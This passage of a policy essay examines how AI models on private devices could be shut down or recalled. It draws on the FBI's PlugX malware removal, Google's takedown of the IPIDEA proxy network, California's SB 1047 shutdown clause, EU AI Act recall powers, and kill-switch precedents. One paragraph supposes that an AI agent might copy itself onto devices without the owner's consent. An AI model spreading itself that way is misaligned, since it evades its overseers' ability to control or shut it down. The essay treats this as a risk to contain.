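According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, hackers working for the Chinese government used this version of PlugX to control computers and steal information. Infected computers contacted a server for instructions. The French security company Sekoia found the server in September 2023, and French police had taken control of the hackers' infrastructure by July 2024, as Courthouse News reports. The server could then answer infected computers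 with a command that PlugX already recognised, which made the malware delete the files it had created, stop running and delete itself.

The FBI tested the command first and found that it neither disrupted the computers' normal functions nor collected their contents. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants for the operation, starting in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. By then the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

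Most owners had not known they had the malware. The court let the government delay public disclosure until January, according to The Record, and the FBI then began informing owners through their internet providers. Some learned of the deletion months after it happened. The secrecy was probably necessary at first, because a public warning could have given the hackers time to respond.

It is hard to tell how much of the malware survived. The FBI had counted at least 45,000 American internet addresses in contact with the server since September 2023, according to Vumetric's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025). A home computer's address can change many times in a year, so the operation may have missed fewer than 40,000 computers. Any machine that stayed offline until the warrants expired would have missed the command.

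The FBI could reasonably assume that owners would have agreed, since hardly anyone wants a foreign government's malware on their computer. That assumption would not hold for an AI model the owner had chosen to install. To approve deleting such a model, a court would need a different justification, such as danger to other people.

### Google's action against IPIDEA

IPIDEA ran one of the largest residential proxy networks, which rent out household internet connections. It paid app developers to include its code, and many of the apps Google examined did not disclose to users that their devices would join the network, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Proxy Network*. Google counted more than 550 groups of attackers using IPIDEA in one week of January 2026.

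IPIDEA's network had a weak point that an inference network with a coordinator would share. Each device first contacted one of IPIDEA's web domains to find out which of about 7,400 servers to take work from. Google obtained court orders to take down those domains, so devices could no longer find the servers. It also took down the websites that IPIDEA used to attract customers. *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (Babu, 2026) reports that Google announced the operation on 28 January and that at least 13 proxy brands went offline.

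This cut devices off from their coordinator but left the code on them. Play Protect, Android's built-in security service, dealt with some of it by warning owners, removing apps that contained it and blocking new installations, as Android Authority explains. Uren cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google's actions would remove more than nine million Android devices from the network. But Play Protect works only on devices Google has certified, and many cheap TV boxes are uncertified. Google also identified 3,075 Windows files connected to the network, but had to pass the information to others and rely on them to act.

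Google warned Android owners but didn't ask their permission for the removal. Most people in residential proxy networks don't know they have joined, so the removal helped them. A few join deliberately to earn a little money, and Google may have overridden some of those choices. It was entitled to, because people who agree to lend their connection can't also consent for those whom attackers target through it.

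The effect was smaller than one would expect from the number of lost devices. In July, Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged in *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) that proxy companies that lose devices start buying capacity from competitors and reselling it. A researcher told KrebsOnSecurity that one competitor, NetNut, had become more popular after IPIDEA's losses. On 2 July the FBI seized hundreds of domains linked to NetNut, which had at least two million devices. Google now thinks that lasting disruption will require action against several connected companies.

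Inference networks could recover in the same way. If a regulator closed Darkbloom, OpenRouter could send its prompts to another network, and many of Darkbloom's hosts might move there too.

AI could also reach a device without the owner's consent, for example if an intruder installed it or an AI agent copied itself there. Removing it would take away nothing the owner wanted, so PlugX is a reasonable model for the response, with a court order, a tested command and notice to owners. But the police might have no server to seize and no command to send. Owners, security companies and internet providers would then have to clean up devices separately, and copies on neglected machines could last for years.

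### California's "full shutdown"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training certain large AI models. It would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than $10^{26}$ operations. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

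The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model itself and all its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". It counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. A copy downloaded to somebody's laptop was therefore a derivative, but the developer didn't control it and didn't have to be able to stop it.

This limit was sensible, because nobody can promise to switch off computers they have no access to. Without it, the bill would in effect have banned developers from publishing the weights of these models. But the limit meant that once a developer had published a model's weights, its shutdown duty covered a smaller share of the existing copies. Other clauses partly made up for this by forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

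The bill didn't define control, and that omission would have mattered for models like the one in Chrome. A company that can delete a model from a customer's laptop through an update arguably controls that copy, and the EU's Product Liability Directive treats the power to supply updates as a form of control. The bill would hardly have affected models that run on phones, though. By the usual formula for training compute, a model with 4 billion weights reaches $10^{26}$ operations only after training on about 4,200 trillion tokens, more than 100 times the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

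Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The same concern applies on a smaller scale to private devices, since a clinic or a disabled person may depend on a local model. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, has no shutdown clause.

### Withdrawal and recall in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of definitions from the AI Act, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal is meant to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall is meant to get back, take out of service or disable a system that deployers already have. If Google stopped offering Gemini Nano for download, that would resemble a withdrawal, while an update that deleted the model from people's laptops would resemble a recall.

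Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to request either measure from the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows this where "necessary and appropriate", and lets the Commission hold talks with the provider first. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

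The definitions fit private devices badly. Private use doesn't make someone a deployer, so on a literal reading a recall would cover an accountant's office laptop but not their personal phone. The definitions also refer to AI systems, whereas Article 93 refers to models. A court would probably still apply a recall to private devices, because excluding consumers would make little sense. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding private users to the definition.

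A recall under Article 93 also binds only the provider, so it doesn't require an owner who has saved the weights to delete them. Because a recall is a measure "aiming to" disable the system, a provider would probably comply by sending the update to every device it could reach, even if 3 million copies remained.

National authorities can also recall high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 83*, they can do so when a provider persistently fails to correct formal faults, such as a missing registration or incomplete documents. Owners could therefore lose a system that works well because its provider neglected the paperwork. In such a case, blocking new sales usually makes more sense than disabling devices people already own.

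A software maker that recalls software by update must also consider owners who have turned updates off. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from 11 December 2027, requires makers to turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate, but also to give owners an easy way to opt out and let them postpone updates. In the formula above, the default raises $a$, and the opt-out keeps it below 1. European lawmakers evidently accepted that some devices would stay unprotected.

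The Act also requires makers to supply security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. An update that stops websites from stealing data through an on-device model is clearly a security update. One that disables the model because it produces false headlines probably isn't, since the fault doesn't expose the device to attack. If makers keep the two apart, owners can install security patches and still refuse an update that disables the model, which is good for owners but makes a recall less complete.

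### A switch that owners can't refuse

If owners can refuse a shutdown, some copies of the AI will always keep running. A software maker could prevent this by building an off switch that works without the owner's consent. This is plausible, since Android already makes some background transfers that owners can't turn off. But such a switch would give someone else the final say over a machine the owner bought.

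Hosts don't face this dilemma. When a coordinator stops sending prompts to a Mac, the owner loses some income but keeps full control of the machine. Nobody has a right to receive strangers' work indefinitely. The difficult cases involve models that owners use for their own purposes.

The case for a compulsory switch is strongest when a model endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Suppose a company installs a model on 100 million laptops, and researchers discover that a simple prompt makes it give reliable help with a biological weapon. An owner who refuses the update keeps a useful writing assistant but puts other people at risk. With the invented values above, 3 million working copies would remain, and a terrorist would need only one. Many of the owners would have turned off updates years earlier for some other reason, without making a decision about this one.

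Companies have disabled dangerous products remotely before. In 2016 Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 phone because its batteries could catch fire. Customers had returned more than 93% of the phones sold in the United States by December, and Samsung then sent the rest an update that stopped them from charging. Verizon, a mobile network, at first refused to distribute the update because customers travelling over the holidays might have no other phone in an emergency.

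A compulsory off switch would be a target for attackers, which is a better reason for the owner's veto than the bare claim that a laptop is private property. Uren reports that on 20 January 2026, someone broke into the update system of eScan, an antivirus program, and used it to send malware to customers for about an hour. Anyone who took over a compulsory off switch could disable every device it covered, and owners would have no way to opt out beforehand.

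Remote limits can also affect people they aren't meant for. Uren describes how, in early 2026, SpaceX stopped Russian forces from flying long-range drones with its Starlink satellite service by cutting off terminals in Ukraine that moved faster than 75 km/h. This also stopped Ukrainian forces from using Starlink in fast vehicles. A government could also deliberately misuse an off switch, for example by ordering a company to disable a model that answers questions about a banned political party.

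The most serious objection is that the switch would not stop the people it is most needed to stop. A careful terrorist would copy the weights before the shutdown and run them in another program. Preventing that would require computers to refuse any model that some authority had not approved. This would take far more control away from owners than an off switch in one browser, and it would affect every owner who runs open weights for ordinary reasons.

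Supporters can reply that the switch, like a filter, would still stop careless people, such as an angry teenager who tries whatever is already on the laptop but never looks for a saved copy of a withdrawn model. That is a good enough reason to have a switch for a dangerous model that a software maker distributes to millions of people, but not to lock every computer.

### Conditions for using it

A switch is easier to accept if its holder can use it only under strict conditions. In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the seller had no right to sell the book. Amazon refunded the customers, but one of them, a student named Justin Gawronski, sued because the deletion had made his notes on the text useless. In the settlement, Amazon promised not to delete books from American customers' Kindles except in certain cases,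 such as when the customer consented or got a refund, when a court or regulator ordered it, or when the customer or device needed protection from something like malicious code.

One possible condition is to allow remote shutdown only in emergencies. This would keep the maker from disabling a model over paperwork or to sell a newer one. But someone has to decide what counts as an emergency, and a company facing bad publicity may declare one too readily. A time limit would help. For example, a shutdown could end after 14 days unless a court extended it. The maker should leave the weights on the device during that time so that a mistaken shutdown is easy to reverse.

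Another option is to require a court order, like the one the FBI obtained for PlugX. A judge can ask whether the danger is real and whether a narrower measure, such as disabling one feature, would be enough. The disadvantage is delay. Sezaneh Seymour, who wrote a report on using civil lawsuits to take down criminal networks, told Uren that "while criminals move in seconds, the legal process can take months". Seymour proposes a specialised court for these cases, and a similar court could handle urgent requests to disable models. With the values used above, if a company waited a week for permission, all 100 million copies would still be in use at the end of that week, whereas acting immediately could have reduced the number to 15 million. In a true emergency, it makes more sense to let the company act at once and have a judge review the decision within days.

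A weaker condition would let the maker act freely as long as it tells owners afterwards. Owners can then complain, look for a replacement or claim a refund, but notice doesn't prevent a bad decision. It is still worth requiring alongside the other conditions. The FBI kept its operation secret for months to avoid alerting hackers, but a company that disables its own model doesn't have that reason for secrecy. It can immediately show owners a message explaining what it has disabled, why, for how long and how to object.

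The maker should also tell owners about the switch before they accept the model. Someone who installs a model knowing that the company can suspend it for two weeks in an emergency has agreed to a limited loss of control. People who find that unacceptable can download open weights and run them in a program that nobody else can update. They are free to refuse the switch only while they have that alternative. But as long as it exists, no shutdown will reach every copy.
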